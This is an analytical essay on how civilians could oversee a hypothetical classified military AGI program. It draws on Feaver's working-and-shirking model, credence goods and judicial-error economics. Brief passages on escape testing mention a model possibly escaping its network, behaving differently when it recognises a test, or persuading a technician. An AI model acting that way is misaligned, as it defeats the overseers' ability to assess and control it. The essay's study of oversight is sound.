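# How civilians could oversee a classified military AGI program they cannot technically evaluate

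## What would civilians be overseeing, and why could they not judge it?

In the United States, elected and appointed civilians control the armed forces. Congress approves the funding and writes the laws, the president commands the forces, and a civilian secretary heads the Department of Defense. Few of them could design a submarine or a warhead, and nobody expects them to. They set the aims, specialists do the work, and the civilians try to supervise the specialists closely enough to notice when something goes wrong.

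Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would strain that arrangement. Researchers disagree over the term, but it usually means an AI system that matches or exceeds humans at most intellectual work. A classified AGI program would be a secret effort, managed by the defense establishment, to build such a system. The program is hypothetical, as no government has publicly acknowledged having one. If the United States had one, its overseers would be the president, the defense secretary, their staffs and the committees of Congress. Its managers, the officers and defense officials running the daily work, would understand it much better than the overseers.

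### The 2024 proposal

The nearest thing to a blueprint came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) makes 32 recommendations, and the first is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

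They asked Congress for two things. The first was broad authority for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to fund them. The second was a "DX rating" for the goods that AI development needs. This is the higher of two priority levels in a federal system that requires suppliers to fill defense orders before other customers' orders. These measures would speed up the program but don't settle who would check the work. The recommendation also doesn't say whether the program should be secret or whether the Pentagon should run it, though the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests both.

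Overseers would have to hold managers to the commission's definition of AGI, which contains two very different standards. It describes systems "as good as or better than" humans across all cognitive domains, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could equal a competent professional in every field and still fall well short of the best mathematician alive. Managers could therefore announce success early or ask for five more years, and a civilian would have trouble saying that either was wrong.

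Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, told Axios that the project would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch. When asked about humans losing control of AGI, he acknowledged that there were risks to confront but said he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. A journalist writing in The Obsolete Newsletter attacked the recommendation for resting on "threadbare evidence". That objection is about whether the United States should race at all, and does not address how anyone would supervise the program once a government had decided to start it.

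Two later initiatives sound similar but are different. The Department of Energy's Genesis Mission has also drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, but it aims to speed up scientific research with AI. According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it, and it works with a consortium of about 70 organizations. In September 2026, President Trump floated an "AI Force" modeled on the Space Force. *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?* (Graham, 2026) reports that he gave few details of its mission, authority or place in the government.

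### What the Pentagon has in late 2026

The Pentagon's publicly known AI comes from outside companies. In May 2026, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their most advanced models on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) identifies these networks as Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for systems that carry some of its most sensitive information. Officials did not explain the intended uses in any detail, according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*.

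Before that, the department had relied on Anthropic alone for this work. Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, has since called that reliance a mistake. In September he said the move of classified systems to other vendors was about 90 percent complete (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department also runs GenAI.mil, a portal for unclassified work, where ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

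The office in charge of much of this has a new name that could mislead. The Pentagon set it up in December 2021 as the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes how the deputy secretary placed it under Michael's directorate in August 2025. It became the Super Intelligence Office on November 13, 2026, after a September executive order in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Military.com, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), reported that under Marine Corps guidance the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. In research and industry, "superintelligence" usually refers to hypothetical systems beyond human-level general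 intelligence, but the renaming does not mark any technical milestone, and the office's programs and contracts continue as before.

The new label makes oversight slightly harder. In announcing the change, Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, referred to "sovereign Super Intelligence" and to having moved beyond experimental prototypes. If those words appeared in a budget request, a member of Congress could not tell from them whether the money would buy chatbot licenses or something closer to what the commission had in mind.

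It has also become harder for the public to find out who runs the office. An earlier version of the CDAO website named at least nine officials. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that by late November 2026 the leadership page named two, Stanley and his deputy Andy Mapes. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven Smart System, the department's flagship AI software for command and intelligence work, built by Palantir. The Pentagon may still tell Congress, whose committees can ask in closed session.

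A separate body with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates AI policy across the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and it has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It met AI companies in early December. The companies promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and, according to the White House, want an independent committee to meet by January 31, 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports. Those promises cover what the companies do with their own models. They would not apply to a secret Pentagon program, and no announcement up to early December 2026 suggests that one exists.

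### From voters to machines

A classified AGI program would be near the end of a long chain of delegation. Voters choose Congress and the president, who hand the work to the defense secretary and the program's managers under the secretary. The managers hire contractors because the contractors have the engineers and the computers. The contractors build the AI systems, which carry out tasks.

Economists call someone who delegates a task the principal and someone who carries it out the agent. (Programmers also use "agent" for software that acts on its own.) The agent nearly always knows more about how the task is going. Most people in the middle of the chain are both. For example, a program manager is an agent when she reports to the secretary and a principal when she signs a contract with a company. The last link, between the builders and the AI system, fits the scheme loosely because the system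 has no employment contract and no career to protect. But its builders do give it tasks without being able to predict everything it will do with them, so they face part of the same problem.

The political scientist Peter Feaver built his theory of civil-military relations on this same pair of roles, with soldiers as the agents. In the Pentagon's AI work, many of the agents are civilians. Michael is a civilian official. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, though he had earlier led the military's Project Maven. But the last publicly named director of the Maven Smart System, Molly Solsbury, was an Army colonel. So a "military" program here means one that belongs to the defense establishment, and the important distinction is between those who answer for the work and those who do it. Even that distinction is sometimes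 unclear. The Pentagon's AI office reports to Michael, who is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and so helps advise the president on the risks of a technology that his own directorate is fielding.

The president and Congress are both at the top of the chain, and they may want different things. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 while Trump remained president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes an incoming majority eager to investigate AI companies and the government's uses of AI, but unsure which committee should do it. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. When managers answer to several committees, each committee may know only part of what they are doing.

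Moral hazard is one of the two standard ways delegation goes wrong. It occurs when an agent takes advantage of the fact that its actions are hidden. In the textbook case, a driver with full insurance may take less care, and the insurer cannot observe the driving. In an AGI program, overseers might order a full set of safety tests before engineers connect any new model to a network, but managers who were behind schedule might run a shortened set and report that testing was complete.

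Adverse selection starts before anyone has done any work. An insurer who cannot tell healthy customers from sick ones must charge them all the same price, and the sick are the keenest to buy. In general, the principal cannot see the agent's type, meaning its abilities and intentions, and ends up with a worse pool of agents than it wanted. A president choosing someone to run an AGI program would meet candidates who all professed caution, and those who most wanted the job might be the most eager to race.

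The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the same problem one level lower in the chain of delegation, where managers are the principals. Anthropic wanted contract terms to keep its models out of mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department insisted on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" and declared the company a supply chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld that label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate the design of its Claude models so that they would not perform national security functions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is a fear of hidden action, because a contractor could alter a model in ways that its customer would discover only when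 the model refused an order.

The ruling deserves limited weight. The majority held that the fear was reasonable but did not find that Anthropic had sabotaged anything, and a federal judge in California had ruled against the Pentagon in a related case that summer. Still, these managers have technical staff and use the product every day, and they told a court that they could not be sure what its maker might do to it. The president and Congress are further removed from the product and have fewer engineers.

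### Not seeing and not understanding

Civilian overseers face two separate obstacles. Secrecy keeps them from seeing the work, and their lack of expertise keeps them from judging its quality or danger even when they can see it. The unanswered question of who directs Maven is a matter of secrecy alone, because the answer is a single name that any layman could use.

To illustrate the expertise gap, suppose a senator with every necessary clearance reads the complete test results for a new model. Engineers gave the model 40 tasks meant to reveal whether it could break out of the network that contains it, and it failed all 40. If the tasks are a fair sample of their kind and the attempts were independent, her staff can calculate with 95 percent confidence that the model would succeed on no more than about 7 percent of such tasks.

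She lacks the expertise to tell whether they were the right tasks. The engineers may have given the model an hour for something that would take a week in a real attempt, or withheld a tool that it would have in actual use. The model may have behaved differently because something in the setup marked it as a test. The real danger may be something none of the 40 tasks covered, such as what the model could persuade a technician to do. The 7 percent holds only for tasks like those on the list, and further clearance would not tell her what the list left out. A specialist at a university might see the flaw in ten minutes, but will never read the report because they have no clearance.

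A layman can still see whether a program has overspent or missed its dates, and can notice when two officials contradict each other. Laymen also cope with technical subjects by relying on other people's judgment and by making comparisons. One of the unnamed officials who spoke to Vincent pays for Claude at home, and said that 20 minutes with it got through work that would take four hours on government systems. That is one person's estimate, and it concerns the unclassified portal, but the official needed no training in machine learning to make it, because a similar product was on sale to the public. Michael offered similar evidence that the switch of suppliers had gone well, saying that military users liked the newer ChatGPT better and found Grok faster. Users can judge speed and convenience for themselves. A secret program that had pulled ahead of the commercial market would leave civilians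 nothing to compare it with, and its secrecy would also shut out most of the academics, journalists and rival companies whose opinions they might otherwise rely on.

That leaves the managers as the easiest source of explanation. Even the Genesis Mission, which works largely in the open, relies on its managers to explain it to Congress. Its director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that he had been sharing details with the relevant committees, giving them demonstrations and providing technical assistance so that they would have the full context. He was also asking them for more money. Nothing suggests that he misled anyone, and a good director should explain the work to those who fund it. But a demonstration shows what a system does on a task the demonstrator chose, and a committee that learned the subject this way would have trouble thinking of tasks the demonstrator left out.

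## How does Feaver's model of working and shirking operate?

A committee in that position could trust its managers, or it could try to make them expect to end up worse off if they ignored its instructions than if they followed them. Feaver's theory rests on expectations of this kind. He first set out the model in a 1998 article and gave the full version in *Armed Servants* (2003). Its central claim is that soldiers choose whether to obey, and that they consider whether civilians will catch them disobeying and, if so, punish them.

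Feaver was arguing against Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957), which held that civilians secure obedience by leaving professional officers to run military affairs. Feaver treats professionalism as one of several influences on officers and asks how civilians check up on them. In *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, Feaver and Richard Kohn (2021) observe that American officers still learn Huntington's division of labor as the normal arrangement, while civilian officials change which matters they leave to the military whenever they see fit.

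### What civilians want

Feaver takes the term "shirking" from economics, where it describes an employee who wants to be paid but would rather not do the work. He applies it to officers who pursue aims other than the ones civilians set, even if those officers work hard.

To say what civilians want, Feaver separates two kinds of goal, which Baker, in *Agency Theory*, sets out in full. The functional goals are about protection from enemies:

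- The military does what civilians asked, and does it in the way they asked if they specified one.
- It makes the fullest effort that its duty requires.
- It is competent to do the job, by some reasonable standard.

The relational goals are about who is in charge:

- Civilians make the key policy decisions, in substance as well as in name.
- Civilians decide which decisions to leave to the military.
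- The military avoids anything that would weaken civilian supremacy in the long run, even while it carries out its orders.

Competence belongs in Feaver's model, even though an honest officer who isn't up to the job has not defied anybody, because a bad result is no better for the civilian when everyone meant well.

The relational goals cover conduct that breaks no order. *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military* (Sulmasy and Yoo, 2007) takes an example from Feaver's book. After Vietnam the military reorganized to rely more heavily on reserves, which made it hard for a president to fight abroad without calling them up. People expected that a president would therefore have to win broad public support before committing troops. The military had used force planning, which few voters follow, to narrow a choice that belonged to civilians.

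Sulmasy and Yoo list other ways officers can resist without refusing an order. Officers can leak information to sink a proposal, or delay a decision until it no longer matters. They can inflate their estimates of an operation's troops, time or casualties. They can also divide the principal, since an agent with several masters is harder to supervise. The political scientist Deborah Avant has argued that British civilians control their military more closely than American ones do because a parliamentary system merges the executive with the legislature.

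Advice is hard to classify as working or shirking, because giving it is part of the military's job. Baker compares the civilian to a car owner whose mechanic recommends an expensive repair. The owner can't tell whether the car needs it, and the mechanic earns more if it gets done. An officer who says a mission needs 200,000 troops is working if he believes it and shirking if he gives that figure because he wants the president to drop the idea, but his briefing may be identical in either case.

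An example from Sulmasy and Yoo shows how easily the label "shirking" becomes contentious. In 2006 Brigadier General James Walker, the Marines' top uniformed lawyer, told a congressional hearing that no civilized country should deny a defendant the right to see the evidence against him. The Bush administration was then asking Congress for military commissions that could deny defendants this right. Sulmasy and Yoo count such testimony as part of a pattern of military resistance to civilian policy, but Yoo, a former lawyer in that administration, was not a neutral judge. Because Congress is also a principal, a general who answers its questions candidly may be working for Congress even if the administration sees him as shirking.

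### What the military wants

In Baker's account, the first of the three preferences Feaver attributes to the military is for particular policies. Unlike a supermarket cashier, who seldom minds what the owner charges for milk, soldiers care about policy because they can die carrying it out. Officers prefer missions that use overwhelming force and do not risk lives needlessly, while civilians may want a smaller and cheaper operation that leaves room for diplomacy.

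Honor is another preference, and it usually works in the civilians' favor. An officer who would be ashamed to disobey may obey even when he could get away with disobeying. Feaver's model therefore includes the professional ethic that Huntington relied on, though other motives can outweigh it.

The military also wants autonomy, meaning less civilian interference in its affairs. This makes supervision itself unwelcome, so even an officer with nothing to hide may resent being audited.

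Feaver also thinks it at least plausible that the traits that help officers win battles make them difficult subordinates, so civilians who promote the best fighters may be choosing the agents most likely to resist them. He adds that soldiers have a moral standing most employees lack, because they have agreed to die for the country if necessary, and a politician who has never served may hesitate to overrule them. The managers of an AGI program would have less of this standing, since few would be risking their lives.

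### Six ways to check

Civilians have several ways of finding out what the military is doing or of steering it. Baker gives Feaver's six forms of monitoring in this order, which runs from less to more intrusive:

1. **Limits on delegation.** Civilians keep some decisions for themselves, such as strategy, equipment or the rules of engagement.
2. **Contract incentives.** A company can share its profits with employees. Civilians have no profits to share, but they can offer lighter supervision in return for good conduct.
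3. **Screening and selection.** Civilians set the terms on which people enter the service and rise in it, which gives them some idea of how those people will behave later.
4. **Fire alarms.** Reporters, think tanks and rival services have their own reasons to watch the military, and they raise the alarm when they see something wrong.
5. **Police patrols.** Civilians go looking for trouble themselves, through regular audits, inspections, investigative hearings and mandatory reports.
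6. **Revocation.** Civilians take a task back, or hand it to another agency.

The order is only approximate, because Baker describes incentives as less intrusive than the limits on delegation that come before them, and those limits can be severe. Sulmasy and Yoo point out that, at the extreme, civilians could write the battle plans and choose the tactics themselves. They would then give up most of the benefit of having specialists and might lose the battle.

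That loss is one of the costs of monitoring. Others are the civilians' time and the hours officers spend preparing for inspections instead of doing their jobs. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) argues that the higher these costs are, the less intrusive monitoring is likely to be.

Economists who study principals and agents disagree about whether monitoring is worth these costs. Some recommend the best monitoring available, while others consider it wasteful and would work instead on bringing the agent's preferences closer to the principal's. Feaver draws on both views, so his list includes promotions as well as audits.

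### The game

Chapter 4 of *Armed Servants* models this as a formal game, which reduces the six forms of monitoring to a choice between intrusive and unintrusive monitoring.

Civilians move first and choose how closely to monitor the military, which then decides whether to work or shirk. If it shirks, civilians may not find out, and if they do, they may not punish it. Baker quotes Feaver's remark that earlier principal-agent models had, surprisingly, left out the uncertainty about punishment. They assumed that a principal who catches an agent shirking always punishes him. But a president who catches a popular general shirking may decide not to punish him.

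Civilians gain when the military does the job their way, but they bear the burden of whatever monitoring they choose. The military gains by following its own preferences but risks punishment. Sulmasy and Yoo, summarizing the chapter, calculate the expected punishment for shirking as the chance of discovery, times the chance of punishment, times the size of the punishment. The military works when the expected punishment outweighs what it would gain by shirking.

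In a simplified form, managers work if:

**detection chance × punishment chance × penalty ≥ gain from shirking**

Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The AGI managers discussed earlier are behind schedule and could secretly run a shortened set of safety tests. Meeting their deadline this way is worth 10 to them, and being punished is worth -100. If overseers discover the shortcut, the chance that they punish anyone is 0.5.

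Under light monitoring, overseers have a 0.1 chance of discovering the shortcut. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100, or 5. This is less than 10, so the managers shirk. Under intrusive monitoring the detection chance rises to 0.5 and the expected penalty to 25, so they work. The break-even point is a detection chance of 0.2.

Now suppose the chance of punishment falls to 0.1, perhaps because the director has become too popular to fire. Even under intrusive monitoring, the expected penalty is only 0.5 × 0.1 × 100, or 5, so the managers shirk again. If overseers were certain to catch them, the expected penalty would still only equal the gain from shirking.

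Because the three terms multiply, strength in one cannot make up for a zero in another. A program could have excellent inspectors and still deter no one if everyone knew that nothing happened after an inspection. The values that matter are the managers' own estimates. If overseers are ready to punish but managers don't believe it, the managers will shirk and learn only afterward that they were wrong.

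Civilians may have reason to go on monitoring intrusively even when managers shirk anyway. In this example, full testing is worth 20 more to the civilians than shortened testing. If they discover the shortcut, they can order the missing tests and recover the whole 20, though the managers keep their 10 because they have already met the deadline. Light monitoring is assumed to subtract nothing from the civilians' total.

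If the chance of punishment is 0.5, intrusive monitoring makes the managers work, so civilians get 20 minus its cost. Light monitoring catches one shortcut in ten and is worth 2 on average, so intrusive monitoring is better if it costs less than 18. If the chance of punishment is 0.1, managers shirk either way. Intrusive monitoring still catches half of the shortcuts, though, so it is worth 10 minus its cost and is better than light monitoring if it costs less than 8. Weak punishment makes monitoring less valuable but not worthless, because civilians can repair some of what they find.

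In Sulmasy and Yoo's reading of Feaver's book, civilians monitor intrusively when they have a good chance of detecting shirking, unless the burden of monitoring outweighs its benefit. Feaver also lists intrusive monitoring as a punishment, alongside budget cuts, forced retirement, military justice and informal measures such as a rebuke, which suggests that civilians may use it to penalize shirking as well as to detect it. A president who cannot fire a general can still send him inspectors, which a general who values his autonomy will dislike. But this will deter him only if he expects the inspectors to leave when he stops shirking, because inspections that continue regardless give him no reason to stop.

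The simplified game has four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | When it occurs |
|---|---|
| Unintrusive monitoring, working | Light checks already make the expected penalty at least as large as the gain from shirking. |
| Intrusive monitoring, working | Only close checks deter shirking, and they cost civilians less than the shirking would. |
| Intrusive monitoring, shirking | Even close checks do not deter, but what they uncover is worth their cost. |
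| Unintrusive monitoring, shirking | Light checks do not deter, and close ones would cost more than they brought in. |

Sulmasy and Yoo use the model to predict that resistance becomes more likely as civilian and military preferences move apart, as the chance of detection falls, and as punishment becomes less likely or less severe.

### The Cold War and the 1990s

Feaver tests the model mainly by comparing two periods of American history. In Owens's summary, Feaver describes the Cold War as a period of working under habitual, intrusive monitoring. Civilians and officers wanted quite different things, but the military did as it was told because monitoring was fairly easy and officers expected to be punished for shirking.

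Officers had reason to expect punishment after President Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded American forces in Korea, for publicly attacking the decision to fight a limited war there. Truman was unpopular and MacArthur was a national hero, so other officers had little reason to think themselves safe. On Feaver's reading, the dismissal led officers to expect a higher chance of punishment for the rest of the Cold War.

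The 1990s are Feaver's case of intrusive monitoring and shirking. Owens reports three changes. Civilian and military leaders' preferences moved even further apart. The Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 had created a powerful chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the popular and politically skilled General Colin Powell held the post. Bill Clinton then became president, and his uneasy relationship with the military made punishment look unlikely. Feaver's 1998 article added that monitoring seemed to have become easier. That would explain why civilians kept watching a military they could not easily discipline.

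Sulmasy and Yoo describe many of the incidents. When Clinton tried to lift the ban on openly gay personnel, the Joint Chiefs objected in person, the military lobbied Congress, and the press received leaks about mass resignations. Clinton settled for "Don't Ask, Don't Tell". Military planners apparently exaggerated the difficulty of operations in Somalia and Haiti. Meanwhile, civilians received more information in real time than ever before, and they picked bombing targets themselves during the Kosovo campaign.

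Clinton's weakness as president cannot explain one episode that Sulmasy and Yoo treat as a leading case of military resistance. Powell gave the New York Times an interview opposing intervention in Bosnia, then published an article there under his own name on October 8, 1992, before Clinton had been elected.

Observers also disagree about how much monitoring there was. Owens reports Feaver's view that civilians monitored the military intrusively in the 1990s, but Owens himself writes that there was practically no civilian oversight of the military in the Clinton years. These descriptions belong in different rows of the table. If two well-informed writers can classify the same decade so differently, the model will be hard to refute with cases like these.

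The comparison also cannot isolate a single cause of shirking. Between the Cold War and the 1990s, the gap in preferences widened and the expected punishment fell, and either change should increase shirking.

The political scientist Michael Desch also found, according to Sulmasy and Yoo, that civilian control had few serious problems between MacArthur's firing and the end of the Cold War, and more afterwards. This supports Feaver's description of what happened, but Desch explained it by the threat from abroad, and thought civilian control was weakest when that threat was lowest. If Desch is right, a race with China should make the managers of an AGI program easier to control. Under Feaver's theory, overseers could not count on this unless they also watched the managers and were willing to punish them.

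Better surveillance may also change what the two sides argue about. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expected commanders who saw their autonomy disappearing to do more tacit bargaining over the resources a president commits to a crisis. The managers of an AGI program might likewise accept closer inspection and ask for more computers or a later deadline in return.

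### How far the model reaches

Feaver limits his theory to countries where the military already sees itself as the civilians' agent and accepts their right to punish it. Soldiers have the weapons, so civilians can punish them only if the soldiers accept it, and many attempts at discipline have set off coups. Feaver grants that a coup is the ultimate form of shirking, in which the agent makes itself the principal, but he thinks the theory would need significant changes to apply to states where coups are common.

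Baker, writing about African democracies, thinks this gives up too much. He argues that as long as a civilian government is more than a front for the army, the two sides are still maneuvering against each other, and the model can describe what they do. He adds that a weak government can get help from its neighbors. In 1998 the Southern African Development Community, a regional bloc, intervened in Lesotho over a suspected coup. The African Union acted against Mauritania's membership after its coup in 2005. Baker also suggests milder penalties, such as expelling a country's officers from foreign military colleges.

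He admits that the action against Mauritania did not reverse the coup and that the African Union's peer review is voluntary. His argument still establishes that the punisher need not be the government whose soldiers have misbehaved, but it is less persuasive about everyday shirking. Neighboring states can see a coup, but they are unlikely to notice a padded budget or a quietly delayed order, and even less likely to notice trouble inside a secret weapons laboratory.

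The United States meets Feaver's condition, and an American AGI program presumably would too, since its officers and civilian managers would accept that the president could fire them. *How do We Watch the Watchers* (Pimenta, 2023) offers a version of the model with two agents, the military and the civilian workforce of the defense ministry. It finds that in Brazil the military dominates the ministry, which can bias the ministry's policies. A second group of agents could give overseers another source of information, provided that the two groups wanted different things, but in a race to build AGI they might want the same things.

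Feaver's model requires that those being overseen accept the overseer's right to punish them. The AI system has never accepted anyone's right to punish it, so the model applies to the people who build and run the system.

Later work has put more weight on motives other than fear of punishment. *Principled Agents* (2017) builds the culture of each armed service into agency theory. Feaver (2024) judged that his 1996 article had been right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice. Thirty years of experience had shown him how much depends on norms, and how military professionalism is strained by the principle that civilians may overrule the experts even when the civilians are wrong. This emphasis on norms is consistent with the original model, in which the power to punish already rested on a norm.

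Feaver's American cases have another limitation that matters more for an AGI program, which is that much of the shirking in them was easy to recognize. Powell signed his article, and any reader could see that the country's top general was publicly arguing about a decision that belonged to civilians. Padded estimates for Haiti were harder to spot, but a president could ask a retired general for a second opinion. The detection chance in the model is the chance that civilians find out about shirking, and in cases like these they had to do little more than see what the officers had done.

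## What happens to the model when overseers cannot evaluate the work?

Feaver's forms of monitoring give civilians access to the work. Audits let them examine the accounts, inspections let them enter the laboratory, and reporting requirements provide senators with documents. Someone then has to judge whether the managers have been working or shirking. The simple model does not treat this judgment as a separate step, because its probability of detection covers both finding the evidence and recognizing it.

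The senator who read that a new model had failed all 40 escape tests had complete access. If managers had picked easy tests to finish on time, she had the evidence of shirking in front of her and missed it. She could also suspect misconduct where there was none. Rerunning a test because a server crashed leaves much the same records as rerunning it until it gives the desired answer, and a layman could mistake the first for the second.

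### More to see

Technology has given superiors a much better view of what their subordinates are doing. Coletta and Feaver compared limited uses of force from different technological eras and found support for their view that commanders bargain more as civilians' monitoring improves. For *Nanomanagement*, Sowers (2011) interviewed mid-level American and British officers who had served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008. He argues that vehicle trackers, drones and remote supervision may leave superiors better informed than their subordinates, the reverse of the usual situation. He also describes superiors who bypassed their immediate subordinates to control what happened further down the chain of command.

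Those superiors were army officers watching other army officers, and a colonel who sees a convoy on a screen knows what it ought to look like. A defense secretary watching a live feed from a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, would have to ask an engineer whether the rising and falling lines meant the run was going well.

In *Epistemic Delegation* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen distinguishes between seeing what an AI system produces and seeing how it got there. He is writing about private firms whose software assembles the battlefield picture for partner armies. Oversight of military aid has traditionally dealt with fairly concrete things, such as weapons transferred, money spent and training conducted. An auditor cannot learn from a rifle count why the software ranked one target above another. Makonnen grants that AI systems may also keep logs that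 make a decision easier to reconstruct. Such logs would help an AGI program's overseers only if they had someone who could read them.

### Adding false alarms

Two rates describe how well overseers can tell whether managers are shirking. The hit rate is how often overseers conclude that managers are shirking when they are. The false-alarm rate is how often overseers conclude this when managers are working.

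The earlier deterrence condition leaves out false alarms, a problem that economists who study crime have dealt with for decades. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012), in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, credit a 1986 article by Png with explicitly modeling both kinds of judicial error. Both weaken deterrence, because acquitting the guilty makes crime more rewarding and convicting the innocent reduces the benefit of staying honest.

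The same reasoning carries over to managers. If they shirk, they collect the gain and face an expected punishment of hit rate × punishment chance × penalty. If they work, they still face false-alarm rate × punishment chance × penalty. Only the difference gives them a reason to work, so they work if:

**(hit rate − false-alarm rate) × punishment chance × penalty ≥ gain from shirking**

Feaver's theory does not include this term. The following example adds it to his game, again with invented numbers. As before, shirking is worth 10 to the managers, the penalty is 100, and overseers punish half of those they suspect, whether or not the suspicion is correct.

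| Inspectors | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Deterrent effect | Managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never accuse the innocent | 0.50 | 0 | 25 | Work |
| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.5 | Shirk |
| Competent | 0.60 | 0.30 | 15 | Work |

The untrained inspectors catch as many shirkers as the inspectors in the top row. They fail because they are nearly as likely to accuse managers who did everything right, so managers gain little by doing the work properly. The competent inspectors miss four shirkers in ten and accuse three honest managers in ten, but they are good enough. With these stakes, the hit rate has to exceed the false-alarm rate by at least 0.2, and theirs exceeds it by 0.3.

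More inspection does not necessarily widen that margin. Suppose that under light monitoring the untrained team had a hit rate of 0.10 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and that under intrusive monitoring these rates rose to 0.50 and 0.45. The team would catch five times as many shirkers, but the deterrent effect would be 2.5 in both cases. The extra inspections would irritate the laboratory's staff without changing the managers' incentives.

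Ordering the team to be tougher has a similar weakness. Rizzolli and Stanca note that a court that demands less evidence convicts more guilty people but also more innocent ones, while better forensic technology reduces both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. Being tougher means demanding less evidence, whereas knowing how AI systems fail is closer to having better forensics.

Overseers could try to make up for poor judgment with a harsher penalty. To deter a gain of 10, the untrained inspectors would need a penalty of 400, four times as large. An honest manager would then face an expected punishment of 0.45 × 0.5 × 400, or 90, for doing the job properly. Few capable people with other offers would accept those terms. Rizzolli and Stanca cite earlier work by Kaplow and Shavell showing that judicial errors discourage people from socially desirable activities, and running an AGI program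 carefully would presumably be one. The harsher penalty would bring back adverse selection by driving off the candidates the president most wanted.

In the basic formula, cutting the false-alarm rate by a point does as much good as raising the hit rate by a point. But Rizzolli and Stanca show that for risk-averse people, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does. In their two laboratory experiments, participants could steal from each other under different error probabilities. Both kinds of error weakened deterrence, and wrongful punishment weakened it more. The difference disappeared when the researchers held the expected utility of stealing constant, so participants did not seem to be reacting to injustice as such. Petty theft in a laboratory is very different from a weapons program, and real managers would have to guess their inspectors' error rates. Still,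 officials with careers to protect are probably risk-averse, and if so, the formula understates the harm that false alarms do.

Some economists doubt that false alarms matter so much. Lando argued in 2006 that deterrence does not suffer when a court convicts the wrong person for a real crime, and Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012), in *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence*, defended Png's result against him. Lando's argument has little force here because it concerns mistakes over who committed a crime. Overseers of an AGI program would usually know who ran the tests but would struggle to tell whether anyone had done anything wrong. Ehrlich suggested in 1982 that punishing an innocent person may strengthen deterrence if other people believe he was guilty. That might deter outsiders, but his colleagues would often know that he had run the tests.

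### How far to believe an accusation

On the overseers' side, an inspector reports that she suspects the managers of shirking, and the president has to decide what to do about it.

Suppose that managers shirk one time in five, perhaps because some of them have more than 15 to gain and even competent inspectors cannot deter them. In 100 inspections, competent inspectors correctly accuse 12 of the 20 managers who shirked and wrongly accuse 24 of the other 80, so one in three of their accusations is right. Untrained inspectors make 46 accusations and are right in 10 of them, about 22 percent. The president would have put the chance of shirking at 20 percent before any inspection, so he learns almost nothing from an untrained inspector's accusation.

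Clean reports are also less reassuring than they look. When inspectors find nothing wrong, managers are still shirking in 12.5 percent of cases (8 of 64) if the inspectors are competent and 18.5 percent (10 of 54) if they are untrained.

Weak judgment can make punishment less likely, even when the president is politically strong and has no personal reason to protect anyone. The simple model leaves this out because it treats the chance of punishment as a separate number. A fair-minded president who knows that two-thirds of the accused are innocent will hesitate to fire them. But with the competent inspectors, he must punish at least one in three of the people they suspect to deter a gain of 10. If he punishes fewer, managers with 10 to gain will start shirking. More of the accusations will then be correct, and punishment will start to look fairer, but some safety tests will already have been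 skipped.

### Asking the managers

Overseers who cannot judge the work will be tempted to ask the people who can. They would then depend on those people, as the car owner in Baker's example depends on his mechanic.

Economists call the mechanic's repair a credence good, a term from Darby and Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *The Economics of Credence Goods* contrasts it with goods that are easier to judge. Drivers already know what petrol is like, shoppers can inspect clothes before paying, and people who buy wine find out how good it is by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may never find out. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) observes that customers still worry after paying, since they may have paid for work that nobody did or that they did not need.

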